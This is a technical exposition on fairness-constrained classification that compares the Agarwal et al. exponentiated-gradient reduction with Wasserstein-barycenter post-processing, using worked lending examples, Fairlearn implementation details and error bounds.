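Agarwal and colleagues treat the Lagrangian $L$ as the objective of a game between two players. The learner picks $Q$ to make $L$ small, and an opponent picks the multipliers $\lambda$ to make it large, with the multipliers summing to at most $B$. If $Q$ violates a constraint, the opponent can set that constraint's multiplier to $B$ and the others to zero, which adds $B$ times the violation to $L$. When $B$ is large, the learner can therefore keep $L$ small only by nearly satisfying every constraint. At the equilibrium, or saddle point, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

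The algorithm looks for this equilibrium by repeated play. Each constraint has a running total $\theta_k$, which starts at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Set the prices to $\lambda_k = B\,e^{\theta_k}/(1+\sum_{k'} e^{\theta_{k'}})$.
2. Call the learner once to find the classifier $h_t$ that minimizes $L$ at these prices.
3. Add $\eta(\hat\gamma_k(h_t) - \hat c_k)$ to each $\theta_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

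This way of setting the Lagrange multipliers is called exponentiated gradient. The multiplier for a violated constraint grows by a factor instead of a fixed amount, and because the multipliers share one cap on their sum, those for the most violated constraints take up a growing share of it. The 1 in the denominator represents the unused part of the cap, which lets every multiplier fall toward zero if the classifiers are fair enough.

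After each round, the algorithm averages the classifiers and the Lagrange multipliers from all rounds so far, then calculates how much each player could gain by switching away from its average. This check takes a second call to the learner. If neither player could gain more than a tolerance $\nu$, the algorithm stops and returns the average classifier.

### From prices to costs

An ordinary learner can carry out the second step because, at fixed prices, the Lagrangian is just a sum of costs over individual applicants. For demographic parity, let $\lambda_a$ be the price on group $a$'s approval rate being too high minus the price on its being too low, and let $p_a$ be the group's share of the data. The approval rate in group $a$ equals the average over everyone of $h(X)$, counted only for members of $a$, divided by $p_a$. Hence

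$$\sum_a \lambda_a\left(\hat{\mathbb{E}}[h \mid A=a] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[h]\right) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[h(X)\left(\frac{\lambda_A}{p_A} - \sum_b \lambda_b\right)\right].$$

Refusing an applicant still costs 1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise. Approving costs 1 if they would default and 0 otherwise, plus an adjustment that is the same for everyone in the group:

$$\delta_a = \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_b \lambda_b.$$

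With two groups, the reduction raises the cost of approving people in the group with the higher approval rate and lowers it for the other group. Weighted by group size, these adjustments sum to zero. Under equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the outcome as well as the group, so it can differ between a borrower who defaults and one who repays, even within the same group.

Many standard learners accept a weight for each example but not two separate costs, so the lower-cost decision becomes the example's label and the difference between the two costs becomes its weight. If the fairness penalty for approving a person who repaid exceeds 1, that person's label changes from "approve" to "refuse" in the training data.

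### Two rounds by hand

Suppose there are eight past applicants, four from group $a$ and four from group $b$, and the learner's only input is whether an applicant's credit record is good, fair or poor. Let the cap be $B=1$ and the learning rate $\eta=2$, and allow no violation of the fairness constraints. This learning rate is much higher than the theory recommends, so that the Lagrange multipliers change noticeably in one round.

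| Applicants | Group | Record | Outcome | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving, round 1 | Cost of approving, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | good | repaid | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | a | poor | defaulted | 0 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 5 | b | good | repaid | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 6 | b | fair | repaid | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 7, 8 | b | fair | defaulted | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |

In round 1, all four Lagrange multipliers are 0.2. For each group, the multiplier for an approval rate that is too high cancels the one for a rate that is too low, so the costs are those of ordinary classification. The learner returns a strict rule that approves only good records. It misclassifies one of the eight applicants (applicant 6) and approves 75% of group $a$ and 25% of group $b$. The overall approval rate is 50%, so each group's rate differs from it by 0.25.

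The running totals become $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ for the two violated constraints ("$a$ too high" and "$b$ too low") and −0.5 for the other two. The formula turns these totals into Lagrange multipliers of 0.299 and 0.110, respectively. The net multiplier is 0.189 for group $a$ and −0.189 for group $b$. Each group is half of the data, so dividing by 0.5 gives the change in the cost of approving one member, which is an increase of 0.38 for group $a$ and a decrease of 0.38 for group $b$.

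In round 2, approving the three people with fair records costs −0.38 + 0.62 + 0.62, or about 0.87, while refusing them costs 1. The learner therefore returns a lenient rule that approves everyone with a good or fair record. This rule makes two mistakes and approves 75% of group $a$ and 100% of group $b$, so the disparity has reversed.

The multipliers on the fairness constraints then fall, and the strict rule returns in round 3. From round 4, the run repeats a cycle of two rounds with the lenient rule followed by one with the strict rule. The average over all rounds approaches a mixture that uses the lenient rule two thirds of the time. That mixture approves every good record, two thirds of fair records and no poor ones, which gives both groups an approval rate of 75%. Its error rate is 5/24, or 20.8%, compared with 12.5% for the strict rule alone.

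### Mixtures and single classifiers

No single rule based on the credit record does as well under parity. The only two that give both groups the same approval rate are approving everyone, which has an error of 37.5%, and approving nobody, which has an error of 62.5%. At the equilibrium Lagrange multipliers, the group adjustments are ±1/3, and the strict and lenient rules have the same cost-sensitive loss. Each is a best response for the learner, but only a mixture of the two also satisfies parity.

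Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that implements the reduction, returns such a mixture as a list of classifiers with weights. Each prediction uses a new random draw from the mixture, so repeated predictions for the same person can differ unless the user fixes the random seed.

Some lenders will want one fixed rule even if it is less accurate or slightly unfair, and for them Agarwal and colleagues propose a grid search. The user tries a range of Lagrange multipliers for the fairness constraints, trains one classifier for each setting, and keeps the one with the best compromise between error and disparity. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over only one number, because the adjustment for one group determines the adjustment for the other. Equalized odds requires two. The method becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. With four groups, demographic parity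 requires three numbers and equalized odds six, so trying ten values for each number would mean training 1,000 classifiers for demographic parity or a million for equalized odds.

A grid search can also miss parity. For the eight applicants, no setting of the penalties makes either "approve everyone" or "approve nobody" the learner's best response. The fairest rule the search can find is the lenient one, which leaves a gap of 25 points.

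### What the guarantees promise

Two guarantees follow from one inequality. Let $\hat Q$ be the mixture that the algorithm returns, $v$ the largest amount by which it exceeds a permitted violation on the training data, and $Q$ any mixture that satisfies all the constraints there. Because neither player can gain more than $\nu$ by switching,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(\hat Q) + Bv \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q) + 2\nu.$$

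Since $v$ is never negative, the returned mixture's error is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best fair mixture. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, $v$ is at most $(1+2\nu)/B$. With $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the extra violation is at most 0.102, or about 10 percentage points.

The 1 in this bound is a worst-case value, for an unfair mixture that makes no mistakes and a fair one that is always wrong. The inequality actually limits $v$ to the accuracy lost by requiring fairness, plus $2\nu$, all divided by $B$. If the best fair mixture's error is only 2 percentage points above the best unconstrained classifier's, the extra violation is at most 0.004.

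The number of rounds has a bound too. Exponentiated gradient is a no-regret method, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed prices chosen with hindsight. Over $T$ rounds with $K$ inequalities, the average shortfall is at most

$$\frac{B\log(K+1)}{\eta T} + \eta\rho^2 B,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest violation that any one classifier can have. The learner has no shortfall of its own, because it sees the prices before it replies. With a suitable learning rate, the algorithm stops within $4\rho^2B^2\log(K+1)/\nu^2$ rounds. For demographic parity, $\rho$ is at most 2 and $K$ is twice the number of groups, so with two groups the limit is

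$$\frac{16B^2\log 5}{\nu^2}.$$

For $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the limit is about 26 million rounds, and each round trains a model at least once. Raising the cap $B$ to 100 reduces the guaranteed slack to about one percentage point but raises the limit to 2.6 billion rounds.

In practice, the algorithm usually runs for much less time. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default and chooses $\nu$ automatically from the statistical uncertainty in the error rate. The cap is controlled by `eps`, which defaults to 0.01. In *exponentiated_gradient.py*, an older copy of Fairlearn's source code, the cap is 1/`eps`, or 100. A run in the demonstration notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb* needed 29 calls to the learner.

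So few rounds can be enough partly because Fairlearn adds a step to the published algorithm. After each round, it solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of all the classifiers found so far. In the example with eight applicants, both useful rules have appeared by the end of round 2, and the linear program would immediately give them weights of one third and two thirds. Exponentiated gradient alone would only approach those weights over many rounds.

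The guarantee still holds if the algorithm stops early, because the algorithm measures how much either player could still gain. If a run reaches the limit of 50 rounds with a possible gain of 0.03, the same bounds apply with 0.03 in place of $\nu$. Users should therefore check this figure, stored as `best_gap_`, before relying on the result.

### New applicants and imperfect learners

The bounds so far concern the training data. For new applicants, Agarwal and colleagues add sampling error, which for most kinds of model shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The error rate depends on the total number $n$, but each group's fairness depends on the number $n_a$ from that group:

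$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) \le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu + \tilde O(n^{-1/2}), \qquad \text{violation} \le c + \frac{1+2\nu}{B} + \tilde O(n_a^{-1/2}).$$

$Q^*$ is the best fair mixture for the whole population, and $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. Equalized odds divides each group again by outcome, so the relevant sample counts are even smaller. To keep the optimization error from exceeding the sampling error, $B$ must grow and $\nu$ must shrink as the sample grows, and the limit on the number of rounds then grows like $n^2$.

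The hidden constants are large. For a group with 500 training records, the sampling part of the fairness bound exceeds 0.30 at 80% confidence, before adding the term for model-class complexity. The bound needs that term because the algorithm chooses among many classifiers using the same records on which it measures their fairness, so a flexible model can look fair on those records by chance. The barycenter's fairness bounds have no such term because that method only looks up ranks in samples that it did not use to choose a model.

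More data and more rounds can't make up for a limited model class. If the learner fits straight-line rules and the best fair rule is curved, the reduction won't find it.

All these results also assume that the learner always finds the classifier in its class with the least weighted error. This is computationally hard for many kinds of model, so practical learners minimize a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, study when such substitutes still lead to the right decisions. Their objective is an error term plus a fairness term with a fixed weight, which is what the learner has to minimize in a single round. They find that the answer depends on how the substitutes for the two terms interact as well as on each one separately, and they verify their conditions for versions of the logistic, hinge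 and exponential losses. But they assume that the learner can choose any function and knows the whole population, so a linear model trained on a few thousand records may not reach the right decisions even with a suitable loss.

An imperfect learner also makes the stopping test unreliable. The algorithm estimates the learner's possible gain by calling the learner, so the estimate is too low if the learner misses a better classifier. Measuring the result's actual fairness and accuracy requires fresh data.

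### Fair scores instead of fair decisions

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extended the reduction to numerical predictions. They require the distribution of scores to be nearly the same in every group:

$$\left|P(f(X)\ge z \mid A=a) - P(f(X)\ge z)\right| \le \varepsilon_a \quad \text{for every } z.$$

With a tolerance of zero, this is demographic parity for scores, which the barycenter satisfies. It contains infinitely many constraints, one for each threshold $z$. The 2019 method keeps only $N$ evenly spaced thresholds and rounds scores down to the nearest one. For losses that don't change too steeply, rounding changes the average loss by at most $1/N$.

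Choosing a score then becomes a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether it should pass each threshold. The total loss is a constant plus the small changes from each threshold passed. For the loss $(y-u)^2/2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $u$ the score, passing threshold $z$ has a cost proportional to $z-y$, apart from a small rounding error. If the outcome is 0.6, $z-y$ is $-0.3$ at the threshold 0.3 and $0.3$ at the threshold 0.9. Passing the first lowers the loss and passing the second raises it, so the loss is lowest when the score is around 0.6.

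With $N$ thresholds, a data set of $n$ people therefore becomes a classification problem with $n \times N$ rows, one for each pair of person and threshold. Each group has its own two Lagrange multipliers at each threshold, which adjust the costs as before. The learner must use a single function $f$ for all the thresholds and predict the positive class at threshold $z$ whenever $f(x)\ge z$.

The limit on rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. With two groups and 40 thresholds there are 160 inequalities instead of four, and for $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$ the limit rises from 26 million to 81 million. The slack in each constraint becomes $(2+2\nu)/B$, about 0.20, because the costs now range from −1 to 1. The size of the data is a bigger difficulty, because 40 thresholds turn 10,000 people into 400,000 rows, and the theory requires more thresholds as the data grows. Agarwal,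 Dudík and Wu used 40 thresholds in their experiments and ran this version only on their three small data sets, which had about 2,000 records each.

A faster version of the reduction keeps one row per person. For each combination of outcome and group, it finds the score with the lowest cost under the current penalties and uses that score as the person's target. An ordinary least-squares learner then fits a model to the targets. For example, if someone has an outcome of 0.6 and their group faces a penalty of 0.1 at every threshold, their target is about 0.5. This version is a heuristic because it replaces the true cost of each score with a parabola around the lowest-cost score. As a result, the learner may not find the model with the lowest total cost, and the guarantees no longer apply when it doesn't.

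Compared with the barycenter, the 2019 reduction handles more kinds of loss and lets the user set a different tolerance for each group. It can also produce a model that doesn't use the person's group. But it needs recorded outcomes and many rounds of training, and it returns a random mixture of models. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, the library's grid search for regression follows another algorithm from *Fair Regression*, one that limits each group's average loss instead of equalizing the scores.

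### Running the reduction on a finished model's scores

The procedure described so far trains a new model, but it can also correct an existing one. The user runs the existing model once on a set of records and replaces each person's features with the resulting score, plus their group if the rule may use it. The reduction then runs as before. Records that the existing model was not trained on are best, because its scores on training records tend to be overconfident.

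Each round then takes much less computation. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities. Approving someone with score $s$ from group $a$ has an expected cost of $1-s+\delta_a$, and refusing them has an expected cost of $s$, so the best reply is a cut-off on the score for each group. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) reaches the same kind of rule, a threshold that varies between people, without a reduction. A computer can find the best cut-offs exactly by sorting the scores, so imperfect learners are no longer a concern. The sampling error is also smaller, because a rule with only a few cut-offs is less likely to look fair by chance.

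The expected costs depend on the score, not the recorded outcome, so the correction can use unlabeled data. Globus-Harris and colleagues rely on this in a method that also handles overlapping groups. Ten overlapping groups, defined for instance by race, sex and income, can form up to 1,024 combinations. The method needs only ten numbers, one per group, rather than a separate cut-off for each combination. A person's cut-off depends on the numbers for the groups they belong to. The same base score can be used for any number of fairness constraints, whereas the original reduction has to retrain its models for each one.

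A learner that sees the score but not the group can produce perverse results. Among the invented lender's applicants, three in four people at every score between 0.2 and 0.8 belong to the larger group, so the surcharge and the discount cancel at those scores. They affect only applicants scoring above 0.8, who are all in the larger group, and those scoring below 0.2, who are all in the smaller one. The most accurate way to equalize approval rates is to approve everyone above 0.5 and everyone below 0.2, and refuse the people in between. The lender would then lend to its riskiest applicants and turn away safer ones, and its error rate would rise from 28.75% to 33.75%. If the learner may use only a single cut-off, its most accurate option under parity is to approve everyone, with an error rate of 45%.

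Ţifrea and colleagues keep the base predictor frozen without reducing each person to a score. They add a correction $T(x)$ to the base predictor's output, where $T$ is a small model that takes the person's whole file as input but doesn't require their group. Training keeps the corrected outputs close to the original ones while penalizing unfairness, and Ţifrea and colleagues extend this approach to the constraints of the 2018 reduction. The file can then help distinguish between people with the same score, for example because some features are more common in one group. However, training measures accuracy by closeness to the base predictor's outputs, so when the constraint is demographic parity, training gives the correction no new information about who will repay.

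## Do the two approaches reach the same yes-or-no decisions?

If a lender wants equal approval rates across groups and applies both methods to the same finished scores, it will approve the same people with either one. This holds if the scores are calibrated within groups and continuous (so that ties are negligible), and if the rule may use each applicant's group. A barycenter method adjusts everyone's score and keeps one cut-off, while a reduction run on those scores leaves them unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. A reduction that retrains the model on applicants' full files uses different information and can produce different decisions.

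### One pair of cut-offs, found in two ways

On calibrated scores, the reduction's best reply is a cut-off for each group. With a cost adjustment of $\delta_a$, approving someone with score $s$ is the cheaper answer when $1-s+\delta_a \le s$, or

$$s \ge t_a = \frac{1+\delta_a}{2}.$$

Since the adjustments of Agarwal and colleagues average to zero when weighted by group size $p_a$, the cut-offs $t_a$ average to 1/2 with the same weights. At the equilibrium prices the groups also have equal approval rates, so every cut-off falls at the same rank $q$ within its group. If $F_a^{-1}(q)$ is the score at rank $q$ in group $a$, the two conditions are

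$$t_a = F_a^{-1}(q)\ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_a p_a F_a^{-1}(q) = \tfrac12.$$

The sum on the right is also the barycenter's corrected score for anyone at rank $q$. A lender who approves corrected scores of at least 1/2 therefore starts approving at the rank where that sum reaches 1/2. This is the same $q$, so the lender approves the same people.

For the invented lender, the scores at rank $q$ are $0.2+0.8q$ in the larger group and $0.8q$ in the smaller. Their weighted average, $0.15+0.8q$, reaches 0.5 at $q=0.4375$. Both methods therefore place the cut-offs on the original scores at 0.55 for the larger group and 0.35 for the smaller, and approve 56.25% of each group. The barycenter method lowers the larger group's scores by 0.05 and raises the smaller group's by 0.15. The reduction instead adds 0.10 to the cost of approving a member of the larger group and subtracts 0.30 for the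 smaller. Weighted by group size, these cost adjustments do average to zero, since 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.25 × 0.30.

The overall error rate rises by less than one point, from 28.75% to 29.69%. About 9% of applicants get a different decision, half newly refused and half newly approved. The increase is small because these applicants' original scores were all between 0.35 and 0.55, where either decision is wrong nearly half the time.

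A reduction normally returns a random mixture of rules, but with continuous scores the mixture amounts to a single rule. At the equilibrium Lagrange multipliers, approving and refusing give the same loss only for people exactly on a cut-off. Almost nobody is, and the rules in the mixture agree about everyone else. This holds for the exact solution, but a run that stops early returns a mixture of rules with slightly different cut-offs, so applicants with scores close to 0.55 or 0.35 may still be approved or refused at random.

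### Why no fair rule is more accurate

Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, proved that cutting the fair score at 1/2 gives the most accurate decisions possible under demographic parity if the base predictor is the Bayes score and its distribution in each group is continuous and has no gaps. For corrections that use only the score and the group, a calibrated score can replace the Bayes score in this result, as it could in the barycenter theorem.

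The proof begins by showing that the best fair rule uses a cut-off in each group. Parity then forces all the cut-offs to the same rank $\gamma$, which leaves only one number to choose. The error rate as a function of that number is

$$R(\gamma) = P(Y=1) + \int_\gamma^1 \sum_a p_a\left(1-2F_a^{-1}(u)\right)du.$$

The first term is the error from refusing everyone, and the integral adds the effect of approving people from the top rank down to $\gamma$. The error is lowest where the integrand is zero, which is where the weighted average score equals 1/2.

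Under parity, lowering the lender's cutoff approves three people from the larger group for every one from the smaller. At rank 0.4375, their chances of repaying are 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35, so the lender can expect two of the four loans to be repaid. Above that rank, approving another four people prevents more mistakes than it causes, and below it the reverse is true.

In 2015, Feldman and colleagues suggested moving groups' scores toward a common distribution, but for classification this remained a heuristic. The barycenter theorem that Chzhen and colleagues proved in 2020 concerns squared error in the scores, and a score chosen to minimize that error does not necessarily give the fewest wrong decisions.

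A lender that requires demographic parity for its scores loses no accuracy in its decisions compared with one that requires parity only for the decisions. This is because the most accurate rule under the weaker requirement is already a cut-off on a score that meets the stricter one.

### Changing the cut-off later

Lenders with other costs can use the same fair score. Divol and Gaucher (2024) note in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that the equivalence holds at every ratio of costs when the groups are known. A lender that needs an 82% chance of repayment sets its cut-off on the fair score at 0.82. In the example, this is equivalent to cut-offs of 0.87 and 0.67 on the two groups' original scores, and it approves 16.25% of each group.

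A reduction has to find new adjustments for the groups whenever the costs change. This isn't visible in the running example, because its two groups have distributions of the same shape and one pair of adjustments works at almost any cut-off. Suppose a second lender has two groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one and from 0 to 0.5 in the other. Both methods set the cut-offs at 0.667 and 0.333 and approve a third of each group. If the lender then keeps the same adjustments and raises both cut-offs by 0.1, it approves 23% of the first group and 13% of the second. If it instead moves the cut-off on the fair score from 0.5 to 0.6, the group cut-offs become 0.8 and 0.4, and it approves 20% of both. Xian and Zhao list the loss of fairness from keeping old adjustments as a limitation of their own post-processing method, which adjusts decisions in the same way as a reduction.

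The two approaches can also reach slightly different decisions when the lender permits some gap, because blending the original and fair scores is the best compromise for squared error but not always for decisions. For the first lender, moving every score halfway to its fair value gives cut-offs of 0.525 and 0.425, a gap of 12.5 points and an error rate of 28.98%, the lowest attainable with that gap. For the second lender, the halfway scores give cut-offs of about 0.57 and 0.40, which average less than 1/2, and another pair of cut-offs would leave the same gap with slightly fewer mistakes.

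### What parity costs

Gaucher and colleagues also give an exact formula for the excess error. With the ordinary cut-off at 1/2, a calibrated score $s$ leads to a mistake with probability $\tfrac12-|s-\tfrac12|$, so scores far from the middle produce few mistakes. The fair score $g^*$ obeys the same formula on average, and the cost of parity is the difference:

$$\text{excess error} = \mathbb{E}\left|r^*-\tfrac12\right| - \mathbb{E}\left|g^*-\tfrac12\right|.$$

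The lender's original scores are on average 0.2125 from the middle, and its fair scores are on average 0.2031 from it. The difference, 0.94 percentage points, is the excess error.

They also use the formula to show that the excess error is at most the square root of the unfairness measure $U(r^*)$ that Chzhen and Schreuder proposed. This bound improves on earlier ones, which covered only two groups and needed stronger assumptions. For the lender, however, it is √0.0075, or 8.7 points, about nine times the true excess error. The bound counts every change in a score, even one from 0.90 to 0.85, which doesn't change the decision.

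The theorem extends to measures that are not simple averages of mistakes. The F-score, for example, combines the share of approved people who repay with the share of good payers who get approved, and ignores correct refusals. Its best cut-off depends on the whole distribution of scores. Gaucher and colleagues proved that the usual equation for the cut-off $\theta$ still works under parity after replacing the original score with the fair one:

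$$P(Y=1)\,\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(g^*-\theta,\,0)\right].$$

For the lender, this gives a cut-off of about 0.375 on the fair score, an approval rate of 72% in both groups and an F-score of 0.751, compared with 0.758 without the constraint. As published, the 2018 reduction doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the quantity to minimize is an average over people.

### Moving scores all the way to a decision

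A barycenter can also be defined for the decisions themselves. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) treat a decision as moving a score to 0 or 1. Approving a person with a score of 0.7 moves the score to 1, a distance of 0.3, which is also the probability that the approval is a mistake. Refusing them moves it to 0, a distance of 0.7, which is the probability that the refusal is a mistake. The average distance moved is therefore the error rate.

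With more than two classes, the score becomes a list of $k$ class probabilities, and a decision is a list with 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists is again the probability of error. Parity requires the decisions to have the same distribution $q$ in every group, so the lowest possible error rate under parity is

$$\min_q \sum_a \frac{p_a}{2}\,W_1(\mu_a, q),$$

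where $\mu_a$ is the distribution of class probabilities in group $a$ and $q$ may put people only on the class labels. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses the plain distance moved in place of its square. The formula gives the total error, while the barycenter theorem for scores gives only the excess.

The lender's best $q$ puts 56.25% of each group at 1 and the rest at 0. Setting every score above 0.5 in the score barycenter to 1 and every other score to 0 gives the same distribution. The formula holds for any number of groups and classes, whereas earlier results of this kind applied only to two groups, two classes or perfectly predictable outcomes.

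Better prediction can increase the error that parity adds, as in the case of perfectly predictable outcomes, which Zhao and Gordon had studied. If the lender could foresee every outcome, it would approve 60% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller and make no mistakes. To equalize the rates with the fewest errors, it would approve another 20% of the smaller group, all of whom would default. The error rate would be 5%, far below 29.69%, but all of it would be due to parity. When prediction is perfect, parity adds no error if the groups repay at equal rates, but this isn't true in general. If everyone in one group has a 60% chance of repaying, while in another group 60% of people are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default, an accurate lender would approve all of the first group and 60% of the second, so parity would add errors.

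For a finite list of scores, a linear program finds the best fair rule. A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it exactly. The main unknowns are $\gamma_a(s,y)$, the share of group $a$ who have score $s$ and receive decision $y$:

$$\min_{\gamma,\,q\,\ge 0}\ \sum_a p_a \sum_{s,y} \tfrac12\lVert s-y\rVert_1\,\gamma_a(s,y)$$

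subject to

$$\sum_y \gamma_a(s,y)=\mu_a(s), \qquad \sum_s \gamma_a(s,y)=q_a(y), \qquad |q_a(y)-q_b(y)|\le\alpha.$$

The first constraint ensures that everyone with a given score is assigned a decision. The second computes the share of each group that receives each decision, and the third keeps these shares within $\alpha$ of each other across groups. The solution gives both the best distribution of decisions and which people receive each decision.

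A new applicant's score usually won't appear in the sample. Xian and colleagues therefore extract a bonus $\psi_{a,i}$ for each group and class from the solution, and choose the class with the largest value of $s_i+\psi_{a,i}/2$. Suppose a model gives someone probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for low, medium and high risk. If the rule adds 0.10 to the medium class for that person's group and nothing to the others, medium has the largest total, 0.45, and becomes the person's label. With two classes, this rule is a cut-off for each group.

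### How much data the program needs

The program needs each person's score and group but not the outcome. Let $n_a$ be the expected number of files from group $a$ and $m$ the number of groups. For continuous scores, Xian and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\beta$, the gap between groups is at most

$$\alpha + O\!\left(\max_a\left[\sqrt{\frac{k+\ln(mk/\beta)}{n_a}}+\frac{k}{n_a}\right]\right).$$

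If the scores are also calibrated within groups, the error rate exceeds that of the best rule that uses these scores, with the same tolerance, by at most

$$O\!\left(\max_a\left[\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(m/\beta)}{n_a}}+\frac{k^2}{n_a}\right]\right).$$

The symbol $O$ omits a constant factor. As with the barycenter and the reduction, the size of the smallest group determines how quickly the bound tightens. Adding groups has little effect unless they are small, but adding classes has more. With 500 files in the smallest group, $k^2/n_a$ is 0.008 for two classes but about 1.6 for 28, where the accuracy bound is uninformative unless its constant is well below one.

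Unlike the barycenter's accuracy bound, these bounds don't require the density of scores to stay above a positive lower limit. Where few people have similar scores, a small error in rank changes the decisions for only a few people.

### Choosing the approval rate or choosing the prices

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, whose unknowns are prices on the constraints of the original, or primal, program. The primal side of fair classification chooses the common distribution of decisions. For the invented lender this is a single approval rate, and each choice has its own cut-offs and error rate:

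| Approval rate in both groups | Cut-off, larger group | Cut-off, smaller group | Weighted average cut-off | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 32.50% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 30.00% |
| 56.25% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 29.69% |
| 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 30.00% |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 32.50% |

The dual problem drops the parity requirement and instead minimizes the lender's error rate plus $\lambda$ times the gap, which is the larger group's approval rate minus the smaller group's. Any fair rule has a gap of zero, so its total equals its error rate. The minimum total over all rules is therefore a lower bound on the error rate of every fair rule. This bound is 28.75% at $\lambda = 0$, 29.45% at $\lambda = 0.0375$, and 29.69% at $\lambda = 0.075$. Beyond that it falls, to 29.58% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

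Each approval rate in the table therefore gives an upper limit on the lowest fair error, and each Lagrange multiplier gives a lower limit. The lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit are both 29.69%. Barycenter methods work on the primal problem, and reductions work on the dual. The reduction's stopping test measures the remaining gap between the upper and lower limits by computing how much either player could still gain.

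The Lagrange multiplier of 0.075 means that, starting from exact parity, letting the approval rates differ by one percentage point would lower the error rate by about 0.075 percentage points. Dividing the multiplier by each group's share, with a minus sign for the smaller group, recovers the cost adjustments, 0.075/0.75 = 0.10 for the larger group and −0.075/0.25 = −0.30 for the smaller.

### A general rule for classes, groups and benefits

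Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, extends the dual side to many fairness conditions at once. Let $r(x,y)$ be the expected cost of giving class $y$ to a person with file $x$, before any fairness adjustment, and let $g(x,k)$ be the probability that this person belongs to group $k$. They proved that the best fair classifier has the form

$$h(x) = \arg\min_y\left(r(x,y)+\sum_k g(x,k)\,w(y,k)\right),$$

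provided that ties are negligible. The weight $w(y,k)$ is a charge for giving class $y$ to a member of group $k$, or a discount if it is negative. It equals minus the sum of the dual prices for that class and group, divided by the group's share of the population. The prices for each condition sum to zero across groups, so under demographic parity the charges for each class average to zero, just as the reduction's adjustments do.

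When the groups are known, $g$ is 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others. With two classes the rule then becomes a cut-off at

$$t_a=\frac{1+w(1,a)-w(0,a)}{2},$$

which is the reduction's formula with $\delta_a=w(1,a)-w(0,a)$. (Xian and Zhao print the two weights in the opposite order. That must be a slip, because a higher charge for approval has to raise the cut-off.) For demographic parity with known groups, they note that their program can be rewritten as a Wasserstein barycenter problem.

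Their program also has a central rate for each condition. It keeps each group's rate within $\alpha/2$ of the center, so ten groups need ten comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. The groups may overlap, and $k$ may also stand for a combination such as "members of group $a$ who would repay", which lets the same formula cover equalized odds. Combining several attributes makes the number of weights grow exponentially. Xian and Zhao suggest that an iterative game like the reduction's could fit the weights in that case, which would make the reduction a way of solving their program.

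*Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025) lets the user define a benefit, called happiness, that the groups should receive equally. The benefit may depend on the person's file, group, outcome and decision. A linear program then finds the most accurate correction that keeps the groups' average benefits within a tolerance. If the benefit is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the condition is demographic parity. Several benefits together can express equalized odds.

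Artificial loan data illustrate the idea. In these data, men and women qualify equally often, but women ask for $50,000 more, on top of an average of $500,000. Corrections for demographic parity and equalized odds both widened the gap in average funding per applicant. The gap was $25,384 when equalized odds was imposed exactly. Defining the benefit as the amount lent removed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

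But in these data, equal funding means approving women roughly a tenth less often than men, so the new condition conflicts with demographic parity. The correction is also cruder than a group-specific cut-off. It uses only the base predictor's label and the person's group, and changes some labels at random, so it can't account for how much an individual asked for. Pichler and colleagues worked out only the case of two groups.

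A reduction could also impose equal funding, because its constraints can apply to the average of any bounded quantity that depends on the file and the decision. The cost adjustment would then grow with the size of the loan. Giving both groups the same distribution of scores would not equalize funding.

### Where the answers diverge

The two approaches can still reach the same decisions when applicants' scores tie, though some of those decisions are then random. In the earlier example of eight applicants, suppose the base score is the repayment rate for each record within each group. With jitter to break the ties, cutting the barycenter's fair score at 0.5 gives the same result as the reduction's mixture. Both approve every applicant with a good record, two thirds of those with a fair record, chosen at random, and none with a poor record. Xian and Zhao also add small random numbers, which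 reduces accuracy by no more than the size of the noise. A lender who wants a fixed rule can leave the noise out and accept a small gap between the groups.

Miscalibration has a larger effect. Suppose everyone in the invented lender's smaller group is 10 percentage points more likely to repay than their score indicates. The barycenter method uses no outcomes, so it keeps the cut-offs at 0.55 and 0.35. A reduction that uses recorded outcomes would find cut-offs of 0.525 and 0.325 and approve 59.4% of each group. Both rules satisfy parity, and the barycenter method's error rate is only about 0.08 percentage points higher. A reduction that computes its expected costs from the scores would choose the same cut-offs as the barycenter method. Xian and colleagues recommend first recalibrating the scores within each group if labeled data are available, and they bound the remaining loss by the base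 predictor's average distance from the truth.

The equivalence also requires a reduction that can choose a separate cut-off for each group. A reduction that retrains can do worse than the barycenter rule if its learner is weaker than the base predictor.

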